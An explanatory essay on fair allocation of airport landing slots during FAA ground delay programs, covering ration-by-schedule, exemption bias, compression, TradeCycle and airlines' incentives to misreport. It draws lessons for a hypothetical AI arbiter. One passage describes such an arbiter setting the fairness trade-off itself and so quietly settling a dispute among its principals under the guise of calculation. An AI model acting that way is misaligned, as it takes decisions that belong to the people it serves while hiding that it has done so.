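Rotation adds no delay in flight-minutes, because it uses the same slots as RBS. But it produces 4,200 passenger-minutes of delay, 84% more than the minimum of 2,280. RBS produces the same total until C makes its swap, which lowers it to the minimum. A claim that fairness adds only a small delay is hard to interpret without the unit of delay and the plan used for comparison.

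The unit also matters because a late arrival can make the aircraft leave late on its next flight, which is called *reactionary delay*. If one aircraft has an hour to spare before its next departure and another has ten minutes, a 30-minute delay will disrupt the second far more. RBS doesn't account for this. Montlaur and Delgado do, by counting arrival delay plus 1.8 times the delay passed on to the next departure. They chose 1.8 because, in European figures for 2014, each minute of original delay caused another 0.8 minutes of reactionary delay.

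To explore the trade-off, they let a computer minimize

*α* × (unfairness) + (1 − *α*) × (delay),

after rescaling both quantities so that minutes of one don't swamp the other. At *α* = 0, the computer considers only delay. At *α* = 1, it considers only fairness, which here means reproducing RBS. Running it at many values of *α* traces out the best available compromises.

Somebody still has to choose one of them. Liu and Hansen, in *Ground Delay Program Decision-making using Multiple Criteria*, judge programs on equity, efficiency, predictability and use of capacity, and note that each flight operator may prefer a different balance. If an AI arbiter set *α* itself, it would settle a dispute among its principals while appearing only to make a calculation. It would be safer to show them the curve and have them pick a point before they know who will be delayed.

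### Distant flights and uncertain forecasts

The FAA departs from its own ideal when it exempts distant flights. This disadvantages short-haul airlines, an effect called *exemption bias* that Vossen and colleagues measured at Boston. NEXTOR (2004), an aviation research center supported by the FAA, plotted airlines' gains and losses from exemptions at LaGuardia and noted similar results at other airports.

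Suppose B2 comes from the far coast and is exempt. The FAA assigns it the 12:08 slot first, and the other five flights take the remaining slots in schedule order. B's delay falls from 10 minutes to 2, while A's and C's delays each rise by 4 minutes. Vossen and colleagues would let B2 keep 12:08 but count that slot against B's share. Their method then minimizes the squared deviation from what the airlines would have received without exemptions, provided that no flight lands before it is due.

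| | No exemptions | B2 exempt | B2 exempt, slot counted against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's total delay (minutes) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| B's total delay (minutes) | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| C's total delay (minutes) | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Longest flight delay (minutes) | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The correction restores C's delay exactly and removes B's windfall. It overshoots a little, to A's benefit, because slots come in whole units. B1, which was due at 12:02 and would have waited 2 minutes, now lands at 12:16 because another of B's flights came from far away. The medium-sized airline in the Boston recalculation suffered the same effect on a larger scale. Vossen and colleagues note that the method could easily include a limit on the longest delay, though a tight limit would leave more of the bias in place.

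The arbiter could also use this method to count pop-up flights against the airlines that generate them, since a pop-up, like an exempt flight, takes a slot that the arbiter never planned to give it. Airlines would then gain no advantage from generating many pop-ups. The method works less well as a program goes on, because the FAA cannot hold flights that have already taken off. At the time Vossen and colleagues wrote, the FAA did not try to restore equity when it revised a program. They warn that a planner who exempts all but the nearest flights could create a bias too large to repair.

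They did not propose ending exemptions, since forecasts can be wrong. Suppose a five-hour flight and a one-hour flight are both due at 12:00, and the only slots are 12:00 and 12:40. If the short flight gets 12:00, the long one must leave at 7:40 instead of 7:00. If the weather then clears at 10:30, the long flight has already waited 40 minutes unnecessarily. If the long flight gets 12:00, it leaves at 7:00, and the short one plans to leave at 11:40. When the weather clears, the short flight can leave at 11:00 as scheduled, and neither flight is delayed. If the storm arrives as forecast, the total delay is 40 minutes either way.

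The case for *ration-by-distance*, which gives the longest flights priority, is that the arbiter can release the delayed short flights if the weather clears earlier than forecast. But when the forecast is right, the airlines operating those short flights bear the whole delay, and an airline with mostly short routes would bear it in storm after storm. *Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty Based on the Ration-by-Distance Principle* offers a constrained version to reduce this unfairness, and reports that it performs better overall than the procedures then in use.

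Exempting every flight beyond a set distance is a cruder form of the same rule, with two classes instead of a full ranking. *Ground Delay Programs* (2004) treats the choice of which flights to include, based on distance, as an optimization problem. Vossen and colleagues explain why it is also a question of fairness. The planner has to choose before knowing whether the storm will come. A program that includes flights from distant airports delays some airlines unnecessarily if the storm doesn't come, while one limited to nearby airports puts most of the real delay on short-haul airlines if it does.

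An AI arbiter scheduling a computing cluster would face this choice when some jobs need hours of preparation and others can start at once. It makes sense to hold back the jobs that can start at once, because they can use a machine that becomes free unexpectedly. But the teams that own them would be waiting for everyone else's benefit, and the arbiter should record that as a loss to them, as Vossen and colleagues do with exempt slots.

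### What simulations have found

In *Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management*, Bertsimas and Gupta (2016) look for plans that keep traffic moving while sharing delay equitably. Theirs is the largest test of fairness across a whole network, using six days of US traffic from 2004 to 2006, with the 55 biggest airports, the five biggest airlines and more than 30,000 flights. One of their measures counts *reversals*, pairs of flights that land in the opposite order from the timetable. Rotation has one reversal in the six-flight example, because C1 lands before A2.

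On each of those six days, the plan with the lowest cost of delay had between about 500 and 900 reversals. Strictly enforcing schedule order at 25 airports cut these to between 9 and 25, but raised the cost of delay by 13 to 41%. Most of that reduction was possible with a smaller increase, since each day had a plan with fewer than 100 reversals that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest.

Equalizing the airlines' average delays raised the cost of delay far less, by about 1.5% on average and 6.4% on the worst day. The airlines ended up with nearly the same delay per flight, but the order of flights did not improve, and the plans had about 1,000 reversals a day. On these data, an arbiter could treat airlines almost equally with a small increase in the cost of delay, but keeping flights almost in order would increase it a good deal more. *Central Authority–Controlled Air Traffic Flow Management*,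 which presents a later network model, also treats fairness between flights and fairness between airlines as separate.

The difference arises from how much freedom each measure leaves the planner. Keeping every queue in order can waste capacity, because two flights that swap places at one airport may each be crossing other congested airspace. In the earlier example of a region and an airport, keeping schedule order caused 21 minutes of delay when 11 were possible, an increase of 91%. An airline average lets the planner choose which of the airline's many flights will wait, and usually some of them can wait without wasting an opening.

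Bertsimas and Gupta got a lower and better-known figure for the same six days when they also let airlines swap slots, with a limit on how long any flight could be delayed. Total delay differed from the actual total by 0.1% on average and by no more than 1.0% on any day, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to make flight delays fairer*, a reprint of an MIT News article. Bertsimas concluded that "the price of fairness is small".

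That is true of the kind of fairness they tested, in which each airline made the same number of swaps. But one swap might save an airline two minutes while another saves its rival an hour. The baseline also matters, because the price of fairness, as defined above, is measured against the lowest possible delay. A plan's delay can match what occurred on the day and still be well above that minimum.

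Barnhart and colleagues used a measure that falls between strict order and airline averages. As Montlaur and Delgado describe it, the measure gives each flight a threshold, the longest delay it should expect if everyone is served in schedule order, and counts only the minutes beyond it. If the thresholds in the six-flight example are the RBS delays, rotation scores 4, all from A2. C1's earlier landing no longer counts as unfair, as it did when every deviation was added up. Barnhart and colleagues had a computer directly minimize the minutes beyond the thresholds, and Montlaur and Delgado describe the resulting trade-off between delay and fairness as favorable.

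Fairness between airlines may reduce efficiency even less if the arbiter acts months ahead. Jacquillat and Vaze, at Carnegie Mellon and Dartmouth, studied changes to a season's timetable before airlines sell tickets. Their model compares the schedule that airlines request with estimates of what the airport can handle, then moves flights away from the busiest times while sharing the disruption evenly. In full-scale tests on Kennedy airport, it achieved equity among airlines with little or no loss of efficiency under a wide range of conditions, according to Dartmouth College's *New scheduling model puts airlines on equal plane while easing congestion* (2018). A planner at that stage can move flights earlier as well as later, whereas a ground delay program can only delay them. Many timetables probably relieve congestion about equally well, so choosing the fairest of them sacrifices little efficiency.

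The evidence on passengers comes from Montlaur and Delgado's simulation of a busy morning at Paris Charles de Gaulle in September 2014, when 285 flights were due over six hours. They cut the landing rate from 80 an hour to 40 between 6:00 and 8:00. About 40,000 passengers were arriving, and 8,620 of them had connections. They estimated the passenger numbers from aircraft sizes and typical travel patterns, because the European authority that rations traffic doesn't have full passenger data.

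| Paris simulation | Lowest delay found (minutes) | Delay under RBS (minutes) | Price of RBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, including reactionary delay | 2,553 | 3,775 | 48% |
| Passengers, including missed connections | 239,594 | 589,102 | 146% |

Keeping to schedule order adds considerable delay here even at a single airport, because the simulation counts what happens after landing. As in the American study, partial fairness added much less delay than full fairness. Starting from the plan with the lowest flight delay, the computer could remove about a third of the deviation from RBS while adding less than 4% to flight delay.

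The two lowest figures in the table come from different plans. Every plan tuned for flights left passengers with at least 429,630 minutes of delay, and every plan tuned for passengers left flights with at least 3,406 minutes. Passengers still did better under the flight plans than under RBS, even though the arbiter used no passenger data to make those plans. An arbiter that can't see who ultimately depends on a claim may still help them by counting the knock-on delays it can see.

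The 146% gap is an upper bound on what would remain after airlines swapped slots, because the RBS figure doesn't include the swaps each airline could make afterward. In the six-flight example, C closed the entire gap with one swap. The simulation did not test how much of the gap the airlines at Paris could close this way, which depends on how many useful slots each of them holds.

### How airlines would respond

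All of these studies apply a different rule to a past timetable or to the one that airlines requested. But airlines wrote those timetables under the old rule. If the arbiter changed how it shared out delay, airlines would have reason to schedule differently, and the efficiency lost to fairness could be higher or lower than the studies measured.

The Kennedy model equalizes how far it moves each airline's flights from their requested times. An airline that wants to land at 8:15 could ask for 8:00, expecting to be moved. If the planner moved the flight to 8:15, the airline would get the time it wanted, but the move would count as 15 minutes of disruption. The planner would then give more weight to keeping the airline's other flights at their requested times. The press release mentions credits or an auction as ways for airlines to signal which flights matter most, but these wouldn't reveal whether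 a requested time was sincere.

Equalizing average delay gives airlines a different incentive, which is to add flights. Suppose an arbiter aims for an average of 5 minutes per flight. With two flights, C must absorb 10 minutes of delay. If it schedules a third flight that it hardly cares about, its total rises to 15 minutes, but it may be able to put all of that delay on the third flight and land C1 and C2 on time. Filler flights are expensive for an airline, but an AI arbiter using averages would need the same safeguards against claims that are easy to make as one that ranks by registration date.

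Airlines also change the plan after they receive it. Vossen and colleagues point out that airlines may swap slots between long-haul and short-haul flights, so a correction based on distance could have unintended effects. They suggest exercises in which airline staff respond to the new rule, because these decisions change quickly and vary by airline. The war games that produced RBS captured such responses, which a replay of old data can't do.

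The hardest days may be missing too. The six-day study had no data on airport capacity, so its main tests assumed capacity was 20% above the number of flights that actually operated. It also capped each flight's delay at 90 minutes. At Denver the longest delay was 146 minutes, and on such days airlines cancel flights. In most of these measures a cancelled flight has no delay, so an airline that cancelled half its flights could appear to have been treated generously.

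A single bad day can also give a false picture of how an airline fares over time. Vossen and colleagues ask whether an airline that loses from exemptions at one airport might gain at another, and whether the gains and losses would cancel out across all the programs in the country, but they had data from only one airport. The later charts for LaGuardia and other airports show that the bias is widespread, but not whether the same airlines lose everywhere. An arbiter that meets the same principals repeatedly could keep a running total of each one's gains and losses and correct for any imbalance. It would then have to decide how long to count old delays, and principals would have a reason to exaggerate them.

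## Reassigning slots that airlines give up

After the FAA divides the arrival slots among airlines, an airline may be unable to use one of its own. A crew may be about to exceed its legal working hours, a part may fail, or the delay may be so long that the airline cancels the flight. If the airline has another flight that could land at that time, it puts that flight in the slot. Otherwise only its rivals can use the slot, and they can do so only if the airline releases it early enough for one of their flights to get there.

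### Why an airline might keep a slot it cannot use

The FAA depends on airlines to report free slots because it cannot assume that a slot with no aircraft on the way is free. An airline may keep moving its flights among its slots until the last moment, as *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) explains.

An airline has reasons to delay reporting a slot it doesn't expect to use. It may still find a use for the slot, and reporting early saves its competitors minutes of delay, as in Butler's example of a cancellation under the old rule.

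Officials worried about this before the FAA adopted compression in 1998. In a June 1996 memo quoted in *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013), the U.S. Department of Transportation considered an airline that "sits on a slot that it is not planning to use". It asked whether the traffic management system could detect this and whether the FAA should take the slot away. It also warned that an airline had an incentive to create dummy flights, which it never meant to operate, as "extra flights that it could use to abuse the system".

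Taking unused slots away would help only if the FAA could find them itself. If it learned of them from the airlines, confiscation would punish the airlines that reported them. Compression instead gives an airline a later slot in exchange for the one it releases.

### Compression, step by step

The algorithm, as Ball and colleagues and Schummer and Vohra describe it, works through the empty slots in turn:

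1. Take the earliest empty slot and identify the airline that owns it.
2. Among that airline's flights with later slots, find the first that could use this one.
3. If there is none, find the first such flight from any other airline.
4. Move that flight up, and give the slot it leaves to the owner of the empty slot.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the slot that has just opened. When no flight can use it, go on to the next empty slot.

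The table shows two separate runs on the six-flight timetable. In one, A reports that A2 has a fault and cannot arrive before 12:12. In the other, every flight is on time, but B cancels B1.

| Flight | Due | Slot before compression | After A reports A2's fault | After B cancels B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| B1 | 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:04 | – |
| A2 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:12 | 12:04 |
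| C1 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:08 | 12:12 |
| B2 | 12:08 | 12:16 | 12:16 | 12:08 |
| C2 | 12:10 | 12:20 | 12:20 | 12:16 |

When A reports the fault, its 12:08 slot opens up. A has no other flight to put in it, so C1 moves up from 12:12, and A receives C1's old slot in exchange. A2 can just make that slot, so it lands 8 minutes late, entirely because of the fault. Under the old rule, it would have been 16 minutes late.

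When B cancels B1, the 12:04 slot opens up. B2 is not due until 12:08 and cannot use it, so A2 moves up to 12:04 and B receives A2's 12:08 slot. B2 moves into that slot and lands 8 minutes earlier, which opens 12:16 for C2. If B had not reported the cancellation, the 12:04 slot would have gone empty and B2 would still be landing at 12:16.

B's reward is time that C1 could otherwise have saved. If every flight behind B1 had moved up one place, A2, C1, B2 and C2 would each have saved 4 minutes. Compression saves the same 16 minutes in total, but gives C1's 4 minutes to B2. Airline C has no say in this, though C1 is no later than it was before B cancelled. Ball and colleagues list among the algorithm's main features that no airline involuntarily loses a slot it owns and can use.

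The FAA typically runs compression hourly during a program, and sometimes every 15 minutes. A later version, Adaptive Compression, runs in the background. According to NBAA, the software detects open slots at risk of going unused, moves other flights earlier to fill them, and moves the open slots later, when someone may still be able to use them.

### Whether honest arrival times pay

Compression relies on each airline to report the earliest time at which each of its flights could land. Schummer and Vohra proved that the algorithm is *strategyproof* in this respect, meaning that no airline can gain by misreporting these times. Suppose that, after cancelling B1, B says that B2 cannot land before 12:12. Compression then passes over B2 when 12:08 opens up, C1 takes that slot, and B2 lands at 12:12, four minutes later than it could have. If B instead says that B2 could land at 12:04, compression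 gives it the 12:04 slot, and B2 arrives too late to use it.

The general proof follows the same two cases. Compression checks each flight in turn to see whether it could use a particular slot. If an airline falsely reports that a flight can't use the slot, the only possible effect is that the flight ends up with a later one. Falsely reporting that it can use the slot changes the result only if the flight is given a slot that it will miss.

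This depends on Schummer and Vohra's assumption that an airline is better off only if at least one of its flights lands earlier and none lands later. Their theorem does not cover an airline that would accept a delay to a small aircraft to speed up a large one. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that airlines can already make such trades among their own flights.

That right also causes a problem. Schummer and Abizada give an example with four slots, in which the first belongs to airline C and is empty. Airline A has a minor flight in slot 2 that could not land earlier, and an important flight in slot 4 that could. Airline B has a flight in slot 3 that could also use slot 1. If A is honest, B's flight moves up to slot 1 and A's important flight moves up to slot 3. A then swaps its two flights, putting the important one in slot 2 and the minor one in slot 3.

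Now suppose A pretends that its minor flight could use slot 1. Compression puts that flight there, then moves B's flight up to slot 2 and A's important flight up to slot 3. A swaps its flights again, so the important one gets slot 1 and the minor one still gets slot 3. A has gained even by Schummer and Vohra's strict standard, and B's flight has lost a place.

Having airlines arrange their flights before compression runs fixes this. A's important flight then starts in slot 2 and gets slot 1 without A having to lie. Schummer and Abizada prove that this order restores the theorem in general. An AI arbiter that let its principals rearrange what they received would need the same care, because a rule that is safe in isolation may become unsafe once participants can act on its output.

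### Slot ownership and the core

Under CDM, an airline may use its slots for any of its flights and may offer to trade them with other airlines. Schummer and Vohra treat these rights as a form of ownership and test whether compression respects it by asking whether the resulting allocation is in the *weak core*. An allocation is in the weak core if no group of airlines could make every member better off by redistributing among themselves only the slots they started with.

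Compression can fail this test. In Schummer and Vohra's example, three airlines each have one flight waiting. Airline A owns slot 1 and airline B owns slot 2, and both slots are empty.

| Flight | Starting slot | Earliest slot it can use | After compression | If A and B trade only with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's flight | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B's flight | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A's flight | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

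A cannot use slot 1. Compression gives it to C's flight, the next in line, and A receives slot 3 in return. But A and B would both prefer that A give slot 1 to B in exchange for slot 2. Compression compensates an airline for the slot it gives up but does not take account of which trade the airline would prefer. In this example, Compression moves all three flights up two places. If A and B traded only with each other, their flights would each move up three places and C's would stay where it was.

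Schummer and Vohra propose an alternative, TradeCycle, which adapts a method for exchanging houses without money. Each flight points to the earliest slot it can use. An occupied slot points to the flight in it. An empty slot points to its owner's first remaining flight, or to the first remaining flight of any airline if the owner has none left. When the arrows form a loop, each flight in the loop takes the slot it points to and drops out, and the process repeats with the rest.

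In the example, slot 1 points to A's flight, which points to slot 2. Slot 2 points to B's flight, which points back to slot 1, so A and B make the trade they wanted. Schummer and Vohra proved that TradeCycle's result is always in the weak core, and that TradeCycle is strategyproof for arrival times in the same sense as compression. When B cancels B1 in the six-flight timetable, TradeCycle and compression give the same result.

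They settle for the weak core because a stricter version, the *strong core*, may not exist. It requires that no group can make one member better off without making another worse off. If an airline with no flights owns an empty slot that two others want, either of the two can always propose a deal with the owner that leaves out the other, because the owner does not care which of them gets it.

In most markets, economists care about the core because groups that could do better alone will leave. Airlines cannot run their own landing queue, so Schummer and Vohra base their argument on rights the FAA has already granted. Vohra also told Kellogg Insight that airlines may not have time to arrange side deals in the middle of a program. Neither constraint applies when an AI arbiter's principals are free to leave and use software agents. If the allocation is outside the core, those agents could find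 a better private trade within seconds.

### Withheld slots

Neither compression nor TradeCycle removes the temptation that the 1996 memo warned about. Schummer and Vohra show this with a seven-slot example in which airline A owns slots 1 and 3, airline B owns slot 2, and all three are empty.

| Flight | Starting slot | Earliest slot it can use | If A reports slot 1 as empty | If A withholds slot 1 |
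|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's flight | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B's first flight | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A's flight | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B's second flight | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If A is honest, only B's second flight can use slot 1. In exchange, A receives slot 7, which is worse than the slot its flight already has. B's second flight no longer needs slot 2, so B trades that slot to C for slot 4 and puts its first flight there. A's flight then moves up to slot 5.

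If A withholds slot 1, B's second flight goes into slot 2 instead. C's flight then moves into A's slot 3, and A receives slot 4 in exchange. A's flight lands one place earlier than if A had been honest. The other three flights each land one place later, and nobody uses slot 1.

Airlines can manipulate TradeCycle in the same way. In an example with eight slots, airline A's two flights get slots 1 and 6 if it is honest, and slots 1 and 5 if it withholds an empty slot.

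Schummer told Kellogg Insight that this was unlikely to matter much in practice. An airline would have to run computations to find such an opening, and the FAA would eventually notice that the aircraft had not taken off. According to the article, the agency would probably punish the airline, so the brief gain would not be worth the trouble.

That discovery is more useful for longer flights. If a five-hour flight fails to leave, the FAA has almost five hours to find another use for its slot, but few replacements could arrive in time to fill the slot of a 40-minute flight. Rivals may also notice that a flight hasn't left. *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs* (Jensen, 1999), a master's thesis on the first months of the new system, reports that participating airlines received an updated list of every flight's status every five minutes.

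But a missing departure does not prove bad faith. An airline that announces a cancellation an hour late may have been hoping to fix the aircraft. An airline also does not always need a pretence to keep a slot out of the exchange. Schummer and Abizada point out that the FAA let airlines "freeze" flights they did not want moved up, by submitting an earliest arrival time equal to the current slot. An airline could freeze a flight it privately meant to cancel, and no one would see anything wrong until the flight failed to leave.

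Both of Schummer's safeguards will probably be weaker for an AI arbiter. Software agents can run the computations continuously. A dummy computing job, which occupies processors without doing anything useful, is also harder to spot than an aircraft still at its gate, because it may look much like a real job.

### Why an efficient rule invites false reports

The rules so far make no use of how much each flight's delay costs. An arbiter that knew these costs could look for every exchange that helps one airline without hurting another, and stop only when none remained. The result would be *Pareto-efficient*. Schummer and Abizada asked whether such a rule could also satisfy any of three conditions on incentives:

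- An airline cannot gain by delaying a flight on purpose, or by claiming that it will be late.
- An airline cannot gain by misstating what delay costs it.
- An airline cannot gain by destroying an empty slot that it owns.

They proved that a Pareto-efficient rule fails all three if it never leaves an airline worse off than before the exchange. Their example for costs has five slots, all occupied. B has flights in slots 1 and 5, and A has flights in slots 2, 3 and 4. Each slot that a flight moves back costs B 1 unit for its first flight and 3 for its second, and costs A 4, 4 and 3 units for its three flights, respectively. Given the earliest slots the flights can use, only two efficient exchanges leave neither airline worse off.

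| | B's flights land in | A's flights land in | Gain to B | Gain to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 2 and 4 | 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second exchange | 3 and 4 | 1, 2 and 5 | 1 | 5 |

If the rule would choose the second exchange, B can claim that its first flight loses 2 units, instead of 1, for each place it is delayed. The second exchange then appears to leave B worse off, because that flight would lose 4 units by moving back two places while B's other flight would gain only 3. The arbiter has to choose the first exchange, which B prefers. If the rule would choose the first exchange, A can claim that the flight it would move into slot 1 would gain only 1.5 units. The first exchange then appears to leave A worse off, so the arbiter has to choose the second.

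Because the arbiter promises that nobody will be worse off, an airline can rule out exchanges in which it gets the smaller share by exaggerating what it would lose or understating what it would gain. It can also do this by deliberately delaying a flight. In another of their examples, A makes a flight unable to use the slot it would get in a less favorable exchange, so the arbiter has to offer a better one. Schummer and Abizada suggest that an airline could do this without lying, by reassigning a pilot slowly.

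The proof for destroyed slots involves three airlines. A and B would each gain from a three-way exchange, but C would lose a little. A and B each own an empty slot that could be used to compensate C. If either destroys its empty slot, the other has to provide the compensation, so whichever airline the rule would have required to give up its slot has a reason to destroy it first.

These results support the FAA's practice of not asking airlines what delay costs them. They also rule out an obvious design for an AI arbiter, which is to collect every principal's full preferences and search for every mutually beneficial exchange. If the arbiter made all those exchanges and guaranteed that no principal would lose, it could not trust the preferences that principals reported.

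### Rules that never penalize a cancellation

Schummer and Abizada accept a weaker standard of efficiency. Their rules never leave a slot empty if some flight could move up into it, and let each airline arrange its own flights. But the slots an airline receives do not depend on the costs it reports. The rules adapt *deferred acceptance*, a 1962 method for matching students to colleges in which every acceptance is provisional until the end.

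*Online Appendix for Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) describes a simpler procedure with the same result. The arbiter goes through the slots in time order. It offers each slot first to the airline that owns it and then to the other airlines, in an order fixed in advance for that slot, until it finds one with a flight that can use it. Once every flight has a slot, each airline arranges its flights among the slots it received.

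In the seven-slot example, A no longer gains by withholding slot 1. Slot 4 goes to A or B according to the order the arbiter fixed beforehand, and A gets the same result whether or not slot 1 is available.

Schummer and Abizada proved this in general. If an airline postpones reporting a cancellation, no flight of any airline lands earlier than it would have if the airline had reported promptly. That holds even if the airline later brings the hidden slot back and uses it. A rival therefore cannot profitably pay an airline to delay its report, since the delay benefits neither of them. And if an airline cancels a flight that it could have operated, none of the remaining flights lands later.

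They describe this as a reward for cancelling, but the airline that cancels may gain nothing. Suppose B cancels B1 in the six-flight timetable. A2 takes 12:04, which leaves A with no use for 12:08. Both B2 and C1 could land then. If B comes before C in the order for that slot, B2 gets it and saves 8 minutes, as it did under compression. If C comes first, C1 takes 12:08, C2 takes 12:12, and B2 stays at 12:16, so B's cancellation saves C 12 minutes and saves B none.

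B still has no reason to hide a cancellation it has already decided on. But if it is undecided, cancelling would gain it 8 minutes under compression and nothing under this version of deferred acceptance. Schummer and Abizada note that some orders might reward cancellations better on average, but that finding them would require historical data. An arbiter choosing between the methods has to decide whether it is worse for participants to conceal that they have finished with a resource or to keep using it when they could be persuaded to stop.

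The appendix compares the three methods directly.

| | Compression | TradeCycle | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false arrival time helps one flight without hurting another of the airline's flights | Yes, if airlines arrange their flights first | Yes, if airlines arrange their flights first | Yes |
| No gain from delaying a flight, when an airline may trade one flight off against another | No | No | No |
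| No gain from withholding a slot or postponing a cancellation | No | No | Yes |
| Always in the weak core | No | Yes | No |

The failures in the second row are unavoidable for rules of this type. Schummer and Abizada proved that any rule fails this condition if it fills every usable slot, ignores stated costs, lets airlines arrange their own flights and leaves no airline worse off.

Ho and Rodivilov (2017), in *Airport Slot Allocation Problems*, avoid the conflict by assuming simpler preferences. Each airline ranks its flights by importance and would accept any delay to a less important flight to land a more important one slightly earlier. In their method, Multiple Trading Cycles, airlines take turns choosing a slot for their most important remaining flight. If an airline chooses a slot that belongs to another, the owner chooses next. Under their assumption, the method is Pareto-efficient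 and strategyproof, and an airline cannot gain by postponing a cancellation.

The assumption is implausible for airlines because it implies that an airline would delay its second most important flight by three hours to save its most important one a minute. It might suit an AI arbiter whose principals each have one urgent job and several that can wait until the next day.

All three papers assume that a flight always benefits from landing earlier if it can. Airlines have a use for the "freeze" option, which suggests that this is not always so. The papers also consider one airport at a time and leave out payments between airlines. Schummer and Vohra assume that the FAA reassigns slots only once, although in a real program it does so repeatedly. Schummer and Abizada say that their result on postponed cancellations still holds when the arbiter applies the rule twice, with new cancellations in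 between. They say their model also fits research institutes that submit jobs to a shared supercomputer.

### Cancelling only if the exchange succeeds

Under compression, an airline has to release a slot before it knows what it will get in return. Howard (2003) writes in *ETMS/ATMS System Requirements*, a specification for the FAA's traffic management software, that an airline may be willing to cancel a flight if it is sure to benefit, "but does not cancel because it cannot be sure".

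*Slot-credit substitution* lets an airline make a conditional offer. In Howard's example, an airline has two flights bound for San Francisco, one from Atlanta with a slot at 20:40 and one from Dallas with a slot at 21:50. The airline would cancel the Atlanta flight if that got the Dallas flight in earlier, but the Dallas flight cannot arrive by 20:40. So the airline offers to give up the 20:40 slot if the Dallas flight can have one between 20:50 and 21:20.

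The software looks for a *bridge*, meaning one or more flights from other airlines that could move earlier to open a slot in that period. If it finds one, it makes all the changes at once and notifies the airlines whose flights have moved. If it doesn't, it rejects the whole request, and the Atlanta flight keeps its slot. The specification calls for an answer within ten seconds.

On the six-flight timetable, B could offer to cancel B1 and give up 12:04 if B2 can have 12:08. A2 bridges the two slots by moving up to 12:04, which frees 12:08. B2 gains the same 8 minutes as under compression, but B knows about the gain before it commits to cancelling.

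Howard's rules protect the airlines that provide the bridge. Their flights only ever move earlier, and the software must choose them without systematically favoring any airline. It cannot use a flight due to leave within 30 minutes. An airline that is rearranging its own flights can exclude them from other airlines' requests, but the exclusion lapses after 30 minutes unless the airline renews it. The FAA can also turn the procedure off if it interferes with a program. Representatives of American, Northwest, US Airways and United tried out the concept in simulations before the agency wrote the specification.

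Schummer and Vohra are less impressed, citing a 2007 report by Dorothy Robyn on the procedure's shortcomings. They argue that the procedure is too cumbersome for airlines to capture all the gains from trade. They also say that the other airline must take part actively. In Howard's design, the other airline doesn't need to do anything, because its flights are available as bridges unless it excludes them. But an airline busy with its own swaps may well exclude them.

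Conditional offers would suit an AI arbiter because software agents could write and answer them quickly. A research team could offer to give up tonight's processors if it gets the same number before noon tomorrow. If the arbiter found no match, the team would keep tonight's processors. The arbiter would have to make the whole exchange at once, as the FAA's software does, so that no team gives up processors in return for only a promise.

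Compression and slot-credit substitution both begin with a slot that is worth nothing to its owner, as Vossen (2004) points out in a presentation on slot trading. They therefore don't help an airline that wants to trade two usable slots for two others because one of its flights is more urgent. Swaps within the airline may not help either. Baek and Balakrishnan write in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Reallocation Mechanisms for Airport Landing Slots* that such swaps are often impossible, especially for smaller airlines, because a flight cannot leave before its scheduled departure time. Newer proposals, such as the artificial currency that Kim and colleagues described in 2026, would let airlines compete for slots they could all use, so these proposals have to deal with claims about urgency.

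### What airlines have done in practice

The best evidence on how airlines weigh cancellations comes from the offers they made. Xiong's doctoral dissertation, *Revealed Preference of Airlines’ Behavior under Air Traffic Management Initiatives* (2010), analyzed 2,542 slot-credit requests from 2006, covering 6,956 flights. More than half of the requests involved only two flights. For each request, Xiong generated every other feasible way to assign the same flights to the same slots, including further cancellations, and assumed that the airline preferred the arrangement it had requested. Using a model based on these choices, Xiong estimated that airlines would cancel a flight to save about 100 minutes of delay on their other flights.

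A second model in the dissertation covers flights in ground delay programs generally, and its results are very different. For an average flight with no delay of its own, the savings on other flights would have to reach 2,801 minutes before the airline was as likely to cancel as not. The results probably differ because the models include different flights. Airlines send slot-credit requests when they already have a flight they are prepared to cancel, and they are not prepared to cancel most flights.

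In the second model, compensating an airline with a minute saved on its other flights still made it more inclined to cancel a flight, about a sixth as much as a minute of delay to that flight did. Airlines were more likely to cancel short flights and less likely to cancel large or full ones, and the low-cost airline in the sample was the least willing to cancel. The same reward in minutes will therefore free up more slots from some participants than from others.

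Judging by the FAA's figures, earlier methods seem to have left a good deal of capacity unused. The agency credited Adaptive Compression with saving airlines 1.1 million minutes of delay and $27 million in a little over a year after its launch in March 2007 (Drake 2008, *FAA Software Programs Save Time, Money*). Schummer and Vohra cite an estimate that better reassignment methods saved $65 million a year in 1998 and 1999. Filling empty slots therefore seems worthwhile, but these savings do not explain why the slots were empty.

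There is much less evidence that airlines deliberately withhold slots. Schummer and Vohra constructed examples to prove that an airline could gain by doing so, but they leave open whether such opportunities are common. Xiong's data contain only the cancellations that airlines reported and the offers they sent, so researchers can't use them to identify an airline that kept quiet about a spare slot. To measure withholding, a researcher would need to know both when an airline decided to cancel a flight and when it told the FAA. Airline operations centers might have records of those decisions, but airlines have little reason to share them with the FAA or their rivals.

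## Finding out how urgent each claim is

Compression deals with slots their owners cannot use. When two airlines could use the same slot, the better choice depends on each flight's *urgency*, meaning what a minute of delay costs its airline, which only that airline knows.

Suppose flights X and Y, from different airlines, could each use a 12:08 landing slot, and the one that doesn't get it must wait until 12:20. A minute of delay costs X's airline $40 and Y's airline $90. If Y lands first, X's 12-minute wait costs $480. If X lands first, Y's wait costs $1,080. Ration-by-schedule ignores urgency and favors the flight that was due first, so when that is X, the delay costs $600 more than it would if Y landed first.

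The arbiter could ask both airlines what a minute of delay costs them. If a high claim costs them nothing, X's airline can claim $100 and win, and Y's airline will soon learn to claim more. Once both claim the maximum, the arbiter can only toss a coin, which would cost $780 on average.

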